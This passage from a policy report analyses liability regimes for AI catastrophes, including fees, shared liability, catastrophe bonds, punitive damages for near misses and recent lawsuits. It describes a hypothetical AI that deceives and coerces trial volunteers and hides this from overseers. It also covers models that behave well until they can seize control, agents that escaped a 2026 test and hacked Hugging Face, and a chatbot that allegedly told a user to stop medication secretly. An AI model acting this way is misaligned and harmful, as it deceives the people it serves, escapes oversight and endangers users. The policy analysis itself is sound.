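| $131.7 billion (Anthropic, June 2026) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The last column assumes that the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Victims would collect $20 billion from any of the three developers, far more than the smallest could pay alone. But the law would make the richest developer less careful unless something else replaced the lost incentive.

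Exclusive liability also means that victims could sue only the developer, even if a deployer, such as the payroll company that switched off human approval, caused the catastrophe. Trout defends this by arguing that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than their customers, especially as models become more autonomous. Trout and colleagues add that exclusive liability usually limits only whom victims may sue, and that the developer can still seek reimbursement from others who contributed. A law that also voided indemnities from customers, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, would have to keep another way to make careless deployers pay.

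### Fees for the risk above the cap

A government could replace the missing incentive by charging developers for the risk they don't bear. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory indemnity program in which the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing.

In the example, the government would bear $80 billion of the $100 billion loss. A fee that matched the risk would be $800 million a year without the precaution and $400 million with it. The developer would save $400 million in fees and $100 million in its own expected damages, so it would take the precaution. The result changes if the government misjudges the risk.

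| Arrangement with a $20 billion cap | Yearly saving from the $300 million precaution | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | $100 million | No |
| Fee based on the true risk | $500 million | Yes |
| Fee based on a risk ten times too low | $140 million | No |
| Fee based on a risk ten times too high | $4.1 billion | Yes |
| Flat fee of $800 million, whatever the developer does | $100 million | No |

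The precaution is worth its cost to the developer only if the estimate is at least half the true risk. An estimate ten times too high is also harmful, because the developer would then spend up to $4.1 billion a year on a measure that saves society $500 million, or stop training models that were worth having. A flat fee can discourage a developer from training a model at all, but it gives the developer no reason to train the model more safely.

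Unlike damages, the fee doesn't depend on anyone tracing the harm or winning a lawsuit. If the developer had a 50% chance of escaping liability, the precaution would save it $50 million in expected damages instead of $100 million. The precaution would still save it $400 million in fees, so the developer would take it.

Inspections could do the same job without an exact estimate. If the government refused to indemnify a developer that skipped the precaution, and barred it from training without the indemnity, the developer would have to spend the $300 million or leave the business. Inspectors would only need to know that the precaution was worthwhile and whether the developer had taken it. This approach works better for familiar measures, such as cutting test systems off from the internet, than for precautions nobody has invented yet.

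To set the fee, the government would need an estimate of the risk, but Weil's case for liability starts from the claim that nobody can say how much risk a training run adds. Trout proposes surveying experts every year, including developers' employees, because they know things a government agency would struggle to find out. He would pay them according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

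The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 100 experts say whether a disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening in a year, and also predict how many of the others will say yes. If their typical prediction is 20% but 35% say yes, those who said yes earn a bonus and those who said no lose money. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more widespread than others expect, so answering honestly is the best strategy as long as enough of the others do too.

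Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, because their fees depend on it. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee, and making sure that independent experts greatly outnumber the developer's. Two developers could still agree to understate each other's risk, so he would also fine companies for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

Even if everybody is honest, the scoring method can pay experts well for sharing the same mistake, because it compares their answers with one another rather than with what later happens. That is a serious risk with disasters that have never occurred. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

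He also recommends basing the fee on how much computing a training run uses. He criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A fee based only on computing would have the same flaw, since a developer would pay the same fee for the same amount of computing whether or not it bought the $300 million precaution. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover individual developers' safeguards.

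Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research, favouring projects useful to several developers. Under a formula called quadratic finance, the government would add $12 million if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, but nothing if one developer gave the full $4 million. Developers could exploit this by secretly splitting one contribution among several companies, so the government would have to check who was really paying.

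The strongest argument for charging such fees is that governments already provide a backstop for free. A government can't credibly promise to refuse help to the victims of a major disaster, or to let a critical industry collapse. A company that expects a rescue has less to lose, so it takes less care, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard" in later work. The rescue might also protect the company's shareholders, who would otherwise lose everything. An explicit scheme could at least charge for the protection and set conditions in advance. But if its fees were too low, it would make the subsidy more certain.

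### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Benjamin Gil Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. The idea comes from the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails. Each contributing developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

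Suppose that a developer with $20 billion in payable assets would certainly be held liable for a $100 billion disaster, and that four equally risky rivals would share the remaining $80 billion. If the developer takes the $300 million precaution, it and each rival save $100 million a year in expected damages. The developer still wouldn't buy the precaution on its own. But if each rival paid it $50 million a year to do so, everyone would be at least as well off as before.

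This bargain is hard to reach because a rival that refused to contribute would still save its $100 million if the other three paid about $67 million each. The rivals would also need to know that the developer was neglecting the precaution. Friedman expects that sharing the risk would give developers a reason to watch one another, agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for controlling AI systems.

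American nuclear utilities did something similar after Three Mile Island. Their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and shares good practices. Utilities insured by the industry's mutual insurer must join. Trout recounts that when managers at one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

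AI developers would probably find it harder to police one another. They compete for the same customers and staff, and inspecting a rival's systems could reveal secrets worth billions. Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on, so Friedman suggests the statute could exempt genuine safety agreements. Lawmakers would have to write the exemption narrowly, because the largest developers could otherwise use joint safety standards to keep out newcomers or slow a faster rival.

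Shared liability could also lead developers to side with a rival that is sued. If a plaintiff's victory would cost the whole industry $80 billion, every developer would want the plaintiff to lose. A developer's researchers who recognised the work of a rival's agents, as outsiders did in the RubyGems case, would have less reason to say so publicly. Friedman points out that his scheme achieves little if courts rarely hold developers liable.

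Whether the scheme makes developers less careful depends on when rivals start paying. Friedman's simplest option is to wait until the responsible developer has nothing left, so that all its assets are at risk. But he worries that bankruptcy might interrupt valuable safety work or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire the company's technology. Lawmakers could instead make rivals pay losses above a fixed sum, or let an official decide when they pay, and then require the rescued company to repay the money over time. An exception for companies that seem too valuable to lose would lead them to expect a bailout again.

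The scheme would raise much more money than private insurance could. The $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026 and the net assets of Meta and Alphabet at the end of 2024 total about $640 billion. That might cover most of a $100 billion disaster even if the companies' value fell steeply, and at most about 64% of a $1 trillion one. But a disaster caused by one company's AI could also drive away its rivals' customers just when they all had to pay. The nuclear system limits this danger by spreading the payments over years, which makes victims wait longer for compensation.

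### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers sometimes sell the risk of a hurricane or earthquake to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets and pays them a high rate of interest. If the specified disaster happens, the money goes towards the losses and the investors lose some or all of it. Reti and Weil propose the same arrangement for AI developers in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Because the money would be set aside in advance, a developer's bankruptcy would not reduce it.

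Reti and Weil assume that investors in the bonds would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year, and would demand another 8% to 12%, four to six times the expected loss, because AI disasters are so hard to predict. The developer would therefore pay 10% to 14% of the amount raised each year. By comparison, a nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of private cover, or about 0.2%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, but even $5 billion would cover only 5% of a $100 billion loss.

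The high price could make the bonds more useful for deterrence than their size suggests. Reti and Weil would tie each developer's rate to an independent safety index, so that careful developers paid less. Suppose the bonds covered only the disaster in the $300 million example, and investors accepted that the precaution had halved the disaster's 1% yearly chance. With the same markup, the rate would fall from 5–7% to 2.5–3.5%, saving a developer with $1 billion of bonds $25 million to $35 million a year. For that discount alone to pay for the precaution, the developer would need $8.6 billion to $12 billion of bonds, compared with $60 billion of ordinary insurance at a fair price. But nobody expects the market to grow that large, and the developer would pay several times its expected losses for the cover.

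Such an index would need inspectors, evaluations and data that investors trust. Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can replace risk assessment, because developers know far more about their models than any investor does. They also note that bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Reti and Weil argue that if nobody would buy the bonds at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand the bonds.

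The contract must also define the event that makes investors pay. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a certain amount of resources, would be faster but might not coincide with real harm. A threshold for losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about which developer was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a specified technical failure occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies the lack of an accepted AI measure as the obstacle, since a badly chosen trigger could leave large losses unpaid.

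Investors may also dislike the timing of the losses. A hurricane has little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster big enough to use up the bonds would probably also drive down technology shares. Some investors might hedge by betting against those shares, which would add to the cost.

### A federal layer prepared in advance

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal layer that would pay only for losses above two private layers. Developers and insurers would bear the first part of any loss, and the industry would pay for the next part together. CSIS borrows rough sizes for the private layers from Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. The table assumes a $20 billion pool.

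| Loss | Private cover | Industry pool | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 |
| $20 billion | $0.5 billion | $19.5 billion | $0 |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $79.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $979.5 billion |

CSIS has the government pay last so that developers and insurers keep a financial stake in preventing disasters. But that stake would be small if these layers replaced a developer's own liability. With five members sharing the pool equally, the developer that caused a $100 billion disaster would pay $4 billion into the pool and at most $500 million in private cover. The $300 million precaution would save it only $22.5 million a year. The federal layer would weaken incentives less if it paid only after the developer's own assets ran out, as in Friedman's cleanest version, or if the government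 charged a fee for the risk it took on.

American terrorism insurance shows the danger of a government backstop that charges no fee. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and some construction projects halted because lenders required the insurance. In 2002 Congress promised that the federal government would share the largest losses. Trout and colleagues describe that program as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. They still think AI needs some government backstop, and they see the panic after 2001 as a reason to design one before a disaster. In return for its promise, a government could demand security measures and disclosures from developers. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private inspector could produce, from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons.

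CSIS says its proposed database of AI incidents should come first, because without loss data a backstop would be designed "in the dark". It also wants Congress to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be, and which official certifies the event. Merck, a drug company, and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

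Certification would be harder for AI than for reactors. The roughly one hundred commercial reactors are at known sites under one regulator. CSIS points out that the businesses hit by a defective model would have no common regulator, and each would have its own insurer and account of what happened.

CSIS says the federal backstop "would cost nothing" if private AI insurance grows without help, as Sharkey and Abraham predict, because the backstop would never have to pay. This overlooks moral hazard. A developer that counts on federal cover may take less care even in years when nothing happens, and neither it nor the government would see the consequences until a disaster.

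Politics may be the larger obstacle to a government backstop. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* rates one highest for the size of loss it could handle and lowest for its near-term political prospects, because no widespread AI loss has yet forced Congress to act. In September 2026, the Treasury secretary opposed liability exemptions for AI laboratories, and a cap on damages would look much like one.

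### Disasters that leave nobody to pay

All these arrangements assume that somebody will be able to pay after a disaster. Trout accepts that in an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, governments would be as unable to pay as developers. Fees and bond payments could still influence a developer, because it pays them before any disaster. But investors who would not survive the catastrophe have no reason to demand extra interest for that risk, so a bond's price would probably not reflect it. The remaining option is a fee that the government sets, which amounts to a tax on risk.

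The fee would depend almost entirely on the experts' estimate. For a disaster that killed a million people, valued at $13 trillion, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 would justify a fee of $1.3 billion, and one in 100,000 would justify $130 million. Experts disagree widely about extreme risks. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, cited by Friedman, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event, while a tenth gave at least 25%. Weil instead proposes punitive damages after a smaller accident, which would also make the developer pay while it still could, but only if such an accident came first.

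## Punitive damages for near misses

When a developer's system causes a harm small enough for the developer to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened instead. He calls such a case a near miss, or a warning shot. A government fee, by contrast, would charge the developer for the extreme risk before anything went wrong.

His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. That risk had an expected cost of $2 billion, which the participants would split as punitive damages, so each would receive $20 million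 on top of the $100,000.

Courts now award punitive damages mainly for outrageous conduct. In 1998, A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued on economic grounds that a wrongdoer who often escapes liability should pay more when a victim does win. If one victim in four wins, quadrupling the damages restores the incentive to take care. Weil extends this argument to harms that escape liability because no one could pay damages that large.

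### What a court would have to find

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, or the chance of each one times the damage it would do. CP is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages expected from the developer's conduct, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of N. EP and EA adjust that share for how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the larger danger.

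The jury would estimate N as of when the developer trained or deployed the system, based on what the developer knew or should have known. A near miss makes it more likely that the system was dangerous all along. It also makes a catastrophe from that system less likely, because the developer will probably withdraw it. Weil wants neither fact to change N, though how the system failed may help the jury decide what the developer should have known.

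He suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. Testers would list the ways it could cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each, the chance that the model could do it and the chance that it would if it could. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model can shut down a national power grid, a 2% chance that it would do so if it could, and $1 trillion of damage if it did. This adds 0.1 × 0.02 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, to N. The total would be a lower limit, because testers will miss some dangers.

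The court would also have to decide how much harm counts as compensable. Weil told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, though his law-review paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage.

EP measures how much the precautions that reduce a plaintiff's expected injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If they halve both, EP is 1. If they halve the expected injury but cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure for all the compensable harms. Suppose the system in the drug trial also gave 100 other patients the wrong dose because of an arithmetic error, and that fixing its arithmetic would do little to prevent a catastrophe.

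| Victims | Ordinary damages | EP | Punitive damages for each victim | Total punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people the system deceived | $10 million | 1 | $16.7 million | $1.67 billion |
| 100 people who got the wrong dose | $10 million | 0.2 | $3.3 million | $0.33 billion |

The formula depends only on the relative strength of the link. If arithmetic errors were the only compensable harm the system was likely to cause, EP and EA would both be 0.2, and the patients given the wrong dose would share the whole $2 billion. A court would therefore need a separate rule for how strong the link must be before it awards punitive damages.

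### The award and the developer's assets

A developer that pays $2 billion after a near miss may not have paid for the full risk it took. If only one such deployment in ten leads to a near miss, the developer's expected payment is $200 million. The formula corrects for this if CT is the harm people could have expected at deployment. In the original example, CT would then be $1 million instead of $10 million, and every award would rise tenfold. But Weil also writes that estimating CT is mostly a matter of working out how much harm the system actually did, and using that figure would remove the correction.

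The correction matters most for the largest risks. Suppose a developer takes a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $80 billion. If only one such act in ten produces a compensable harm that leads to a verdict for the victim, the award must be $800 billion. That is more than the combined payable assets of Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, which are about $640 billion.

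In general, the award must be N/q, where q is the chance that the risky act leads to a successful near-miss lawsuit. The table shows the fraction of the $80 billion risk that three developers would expect to pay for.

| q | Award needed | Developer with $20 billion | Developer with $131.7 billion | Developer with $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 billion | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | $160 billion | 0.13 | 0.82 | 1 |
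| 0.1 | $800 billion | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.01 | $8 trillion | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

So the remedy for insolvency works only if the developer has enough money, as Weil accepts. He writes that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times what insurers will cover, but with ten near misses they probably can't deter the worst harms. On his figure of $10 billion for insurance, the limit would be $10 trillion (roughly a million deaths) in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

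For catastrophes within those limits, the idea could work well. One example is the developer with $20 billion that would skip the $300 million precaution against a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. It can't pay $80 billion of that loss, so N is $800 million a year. If the chance of a successful near-miss lawsuit is 10% a year, the award is $8 billion, which the developer can pay. On average it pays $800 million a year in punitive damages and $200 million for the disaster, which together equal the whole expected loss. The precaution halves both averages, saving $500 million, so the developer buys it.

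This result also depends on victims being able to trace harm to the developer. If they identified the developer in only a quarter of near misses, the award would have to be $32 billion, which is more than the developer has. Small harms are probably harder to trace than disasters, because fewer people investigate them. But a victim who might win $20 million has a stronger reason to investigate than one who might win $100,000.

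American law also makes punitive damages harder to collect than ordinary ones. When a bankrupt company is liquidated, they rank behind ordinary unsecured debts, so a developer's computing suppliers would collect first. Courts in California and New York don't let insurers pay them. Weil would make developers carry liability insurance partly so that a cautious insurer could restrain managers who think the risk is negligible. But in those two states, insurers would have no reason to charge for near-miss awards, because they couldn't pay them.

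### Whether juries could estimate the risk

A jury would have to estimate the size of the risk, and experts disagree widely about it. Weil calls this a formidable challenge, but he replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, even if unstated. A jury will have seen how the model failed, whereas a regulator has to estimate the risk before release. Juries already award damages for pain and suffering and hear opposing experts. Weil told Filan that very rough verdicts would be good enough if juries did not consistently err in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay.

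Hindsight helps the jury less than this suggests, because the jury must estimate the risk as it appeared before the accident. Random errors also stop cancelling out when some awards exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose the right award is $16 billion, and half of juries award $2 billion and half award $30 billion. The average award is right, but a developer with $20 billion pays only $11 billion on average.

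The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical scheme called "foom liability". The court would check an AI accident against a list of warning signs for a much worse one, and damages would rise by a fixed formula with each sign present. This would limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that many of the signs, such as whether a system is improving itself, are matters of degree, and that giving them all equal weight is arbitrary. He would welcome a formula with inputs that juries could estimate more easily, which a legislature could write into a statute, but he doesn't think anyone has one yet.

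### Malice and the constitutional limits

Under existing law, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages generally has to prove malice or recklessness, which is much harder than proving carelessness. Weil thinks plaintiffs are unlikely to prove either in most AI cases. State courts could drop the requirement, but he thinks they probably won't, and they could hardly drop it for AI alone. Courts haven't adopted Polinsky and Shavell's simpler proposal.

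Legislatures could change the rule, but Weil says their tort reforms almost always make it harder to sue. He hopes a future scare will lead politicians to consider bans or moratoriums on AI development, which would make his idea seem mild. He was still promoting it in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk on the same combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

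No state could remove the federal constitutional limits on punitive damages. Since 1994 the Supreme Court has held that due process restricts the size of punitive awards, and many states have added caps, according to the Institute for Legal Reform (2023), which campaigns to limit lawsuits. In 1996 the Court rejected a $2 million award to a car buyer who had lost $4,000. In 2003 it said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be valid. Each participant in Weil's drug trial would receive a punitive award of 200 times their ordinary damages. If awards were limited to nine times ordinary damages, each participant would get $900,000, and the developer would pay $90 million for a $2 billion risk.

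The Court has allowed larger punitive awards when the defendant's conduct could have done much more harm than it did. In 1993 it upheld a $10 million award to a company that had lost $19,000, partly because the scheme against the company might have cost it millions. But in 2007 it said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to $80 billion in expected harm, but one plaintiff's share of that is $10, and the rest is harm to people who are not in court.

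This may be a bigger obstacle than the ratio. Weil suggests that a statute would warn developers in advance, which might address much of the Court's concern about fairness. But a warning would not necessarily let a jury award damages for risks to people outside the lawsuit. A state suing on everyone's behalf might avoid that problem but would face the separate constitutional ban on excessive fines.

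Another problem is that almost every state lets survivors sue over a death for what they lost, such as income and care, but not for the value of the life to the person who died. Weil points out that a quick and painless extinction would leave no survivors, so the rule implies zero damages. He doesn't expect a court that accepted the rest of his argument to reach that result, but he would like legislatures to fix the rule.

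### What developers might do instead

Developers might prevent the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. For example, a company might train a model to stop telling lies that are easily caught, without making it less likely to lie when it could succeed. Weil told Filan that this worries him. His formula should discourage this approach, because fewer near misses would mean a larger award for each one.

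Suppose the developer with $20 billion halves its yearly chance of a successful near-miss lawsuit from 10% to 5%, but the disaster remains as likely as before. A well-informed jury would double the award to $16 billion, and the developer would save nothing. If the jury kept the award at $8 billion, the developer would save $400 million a year in expected damages. If the chance of a successful lawsuit fell to 1%, the right award would be $80 billion, but the developer could pay only $20 billion. Its expected punitive damages would then fall from $800 million a year to $200 million, even though the public was no safer.

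Hiding incidents would have a similar effect. The developers in several of the 2026 break-ins came forward themselves, when the victims' losses were small. A company that expected to pay billions after reporting a minor break-in would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet. Weil's plan would work better alongside a duty to report incidents, with penalties for hiding them large enough to outweigh the damages a company could avoid.

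Trout expects developers to spend on lawyers. He thinks harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find, courts' estimates of the correlation will be ad hoc, and the resulting signal will be too noisy for developers to learn what to fix. A strong legal team might then look like a safer investment than precautions. Suppose $100 million a year in legal spending halves the developer's chance of losing any case. If the developer takes no precaution, the lawyers save it $500 million a year in expected damages. With the lawyers, the $300 million precaution saves it only $250 million, so it skips the precaution.

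Trout prefers his government fee, because a developer would know the price beforehand and could see which risks it must reduce to lower it. The lawyers in this example would have nothing to reduce, but the fee depends on the same uncertain estimate of risk, which would have to be made earlier.

Some dangers may give no warning, because a system that understood its situation might behave well until it could succeed at something much worse. Filan worried that the most capable systems would either cause no trouble or get away with it. Weil replied that some dangerous systems will have narrow goals and not mind getting caught, and that others will try to seize control and fail. If one model gives no warning, a slightly different one might. He thinks developers only need to expect that near misses are likely, but he admits that nobody knows how often they will come before a catastrophe. If they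 are rare, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

### The break-ins of 2026 as a test

The break-ins of 2026 resemble the cases Weil had in mind. The known damage was small, and the developers have confirmed that the agents were theirs. Yet nobody is known to have sued for the larger risk.

The closest case is a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which Lotz (2026) reported on 29 September in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in San Francisco under California's computer crime law. LASST also cites the state's rule that a defendant can't blame its AI for acting autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without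 merit".

LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change its development practices. Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face* mentions no claim for damages. LASST alleges that it was harmed by having to divert resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public. Even a court that accepted Weil's theory would struggle to link that loss to a catastrophe. Hugging Face would have been the more natural plaintiff, but it did not bring the case.

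Some of the allegations would help a plaintiff seeking punitive damages. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Proof of that might well show recklessness. The advice of OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June to let the test continue might also show it, but a jury could see that as an ordinary misjudgement.

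The jury would then have to decide what the break-in revealed. Cutting the test off from the internet would have prevented it and would also make it harder for a more dangerous model to escape during testing, but it would do nothing about models that the public already uses. The experts might also disagree about whether the test carried a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction. Before any adjustment for near misses that never reach court, the award would be $80 billion on the higher estimate and $80 million on the lower.

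None of the American bills of autumn 2026 is known to allow damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen. The Hawley–Murphy bill would extend the federal hacking statute, which lets victims sue for compensation and court orders. Unless the bill adds to those remedies, Hugging Face could recover only its own losses.

The bill would respond to near misses differently, by letting the attorneys general sue over attempted hacking offences as well as completed ones, according to MeriTalk. Murphy says company heads could also face prison. Criminal law already takes account of harm that could have happened but didn't. Weil gave Filan the example of attempted murder, which carries a longer sentence than assault. A prison sentence also doesn't depend on what the company can pay. But an attempt normally requires intent, and the developers of a rogue agent rarely intend the attack.

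Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu reported, might bring more near misses to court. This would raise q, but it would not by itself increase what each victim could win. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reported that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks the same day Trahan released her draft. According to Leake & Andersson, the AI LEAD Act would let people sue over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product. These claims are for harm a product has already done.

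Senate negotiators were also discussing a duty to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic risks. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof from developers and send in auditors, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The report described the measure as unlikely to pass because President Trump had said that existing powers were adequate.

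The same proposal would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as help with designing nuclear or biological weapons, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Weil has long argued that any federal safety law should expressly preserve state tort claims. Without such a clause, courts might read the law as preventing states from adopting the punitive damages he proposes for those risks.

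## How AI developers have responded to liability so far

A developer that expects lawsuits can take more care, scale back risky activities, spend more on lawyers and contract terms, or ask legislators for protection. The first two lower *p*, the chance of harm, while the last two can only lower what the developer pays for harm. Developers have done all four since 2024, often at the same time.

The best cases for studying deterrence are those where it is clear whose system was involved, the victim can sue and the developer can pay. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement meets these conditions, as do most suits over chatbots and suicide.

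### Anthropic's pirated books

Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. In September 2025, it agreed to destroy them and to pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

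Copyright law makes developers' potential liability unusually clear in advance. A copier is liable no matter how careful it was, and a court can award the owner between $750 and $150,000 per registered work without proof of loss, though the highest awards are reserved for deliberate copying. For 500,000 books, the total would be between $375 million and $75 billion.

The warning seems to have affected Anthropic before anyone sued it. According to Alsup's ruling, the company became less willing to train on pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024, the year after authors sued OpenAI and Meta, it hired a former manager of Google's book-scanning project to find another source, and it then bought and scanned millions of printed books. This is the best evidence so far that the prospect of liability can change a developer's conduct in advance. But Anthropic also kept the pirated library,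 and eventually paid to settle a lawsuit over it.

Anthropic could afford the payment, though it was large. Three days before the amount became public, the company announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors. More than 100 copyright cases against AI developers were pending in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026), so most of the industry doesn't yet know what its own copying will cost.

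### Chatbots and suicide

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died in February 2024 after forming a close attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, and she sued the company that October. Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide (The San Francisco Standard, *Family blames Sam Altman, ChatGPT for teen son’s suicide*, 2025). Both companies changed their products soon after these and later suits.

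| Legal pressure | What the developer changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character Technologies, October 2024 | Adds pop-ups with a suicide helpline, the same week | Heavy press coverage |
| Families in Texas sue it, December 2024 | Announces a more cautious model for teenagers, days later | It had probably begun the work earlier |
| A judge allows Garcia's claims, May 2025, and more families sue, September 2025 | Announces a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, October 2025 | A federal inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill, all that autumn |
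| Disney sends it a legal letter, September 2025 | Removes Disney characters | Little else |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, August 2025 | Introduces parental controls, September 2025 | The same federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| A San Francisco court combines twelve suits against OpenAI, early 2026 | Withdraws its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, February 2026 | OpenAI had tried to withdraw it in August 2025 |

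OpenAI responded on the day the Raines sued by promising easier access to emergency services, links to trusted contacts and stronger protection for teenagers, according to The Shortcut's *OpenAI is being sued for wrongful death*. The parents asked the court to order parental controls, which OpenAI introduced about five weeks later. They also asked for ChatGPT to end any conversation about self-harm automatically, according to Daily Sabah's *Did ChatGPT play role in California teenager's suicide?* (2025), but this was not among OpenAI's promises.

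The effect of possible damages is hard to isolate because the suits also drew wide newspaper coverage and, according to the Los Angeles Times, prompted California's new chatbot bills. Meta was not a defendant in these cases, but in October 2025 it also announced parental controls for teenagers' conversations with its AI characters. It had its own reasons to worry, since thousands of plaintiffs were suing it over Instagram and Facebook.

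The dates also suggest that a suit against one developer did little to change another's behavior. OpenAI could see from Garcia's case what families might claim, and in May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed. But OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until eleven months after Garcia sued, which was five weeks after the Raines sued OpenAI itself. It may have been working on them all along. But if developers wait until they are sued themselves, each company's product has to hurt someone before that company responds.

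OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is weaker evidence that liability deters developers than its timing suggests. In November 2025, lawyers asked for the suits to be combined, and the court heard the request on 30 January, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the model two weeks later. However, OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, before the Raines sued, and restored GPT-4o only because paying customers complained. The suits may have made OpenAI less willing to give in to those customers again.

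### The suit over medication advice

On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan, which no doctor had approved, for her to stop taking her seizure medication within about 25 days, and advised her not to tell her doctors. She died in February, a day before OpenAI withdrew the model.

The evidence in this case is unusually detailed. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that *The New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. A jury could read what ChatGPT told her and when, evidence that victims of fraud or hacking can seldom produce. OpenAI could still argue that she might have stopped the drug anyway, since the complaint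 says she began thinking about stopping when she learned she would lose her job.

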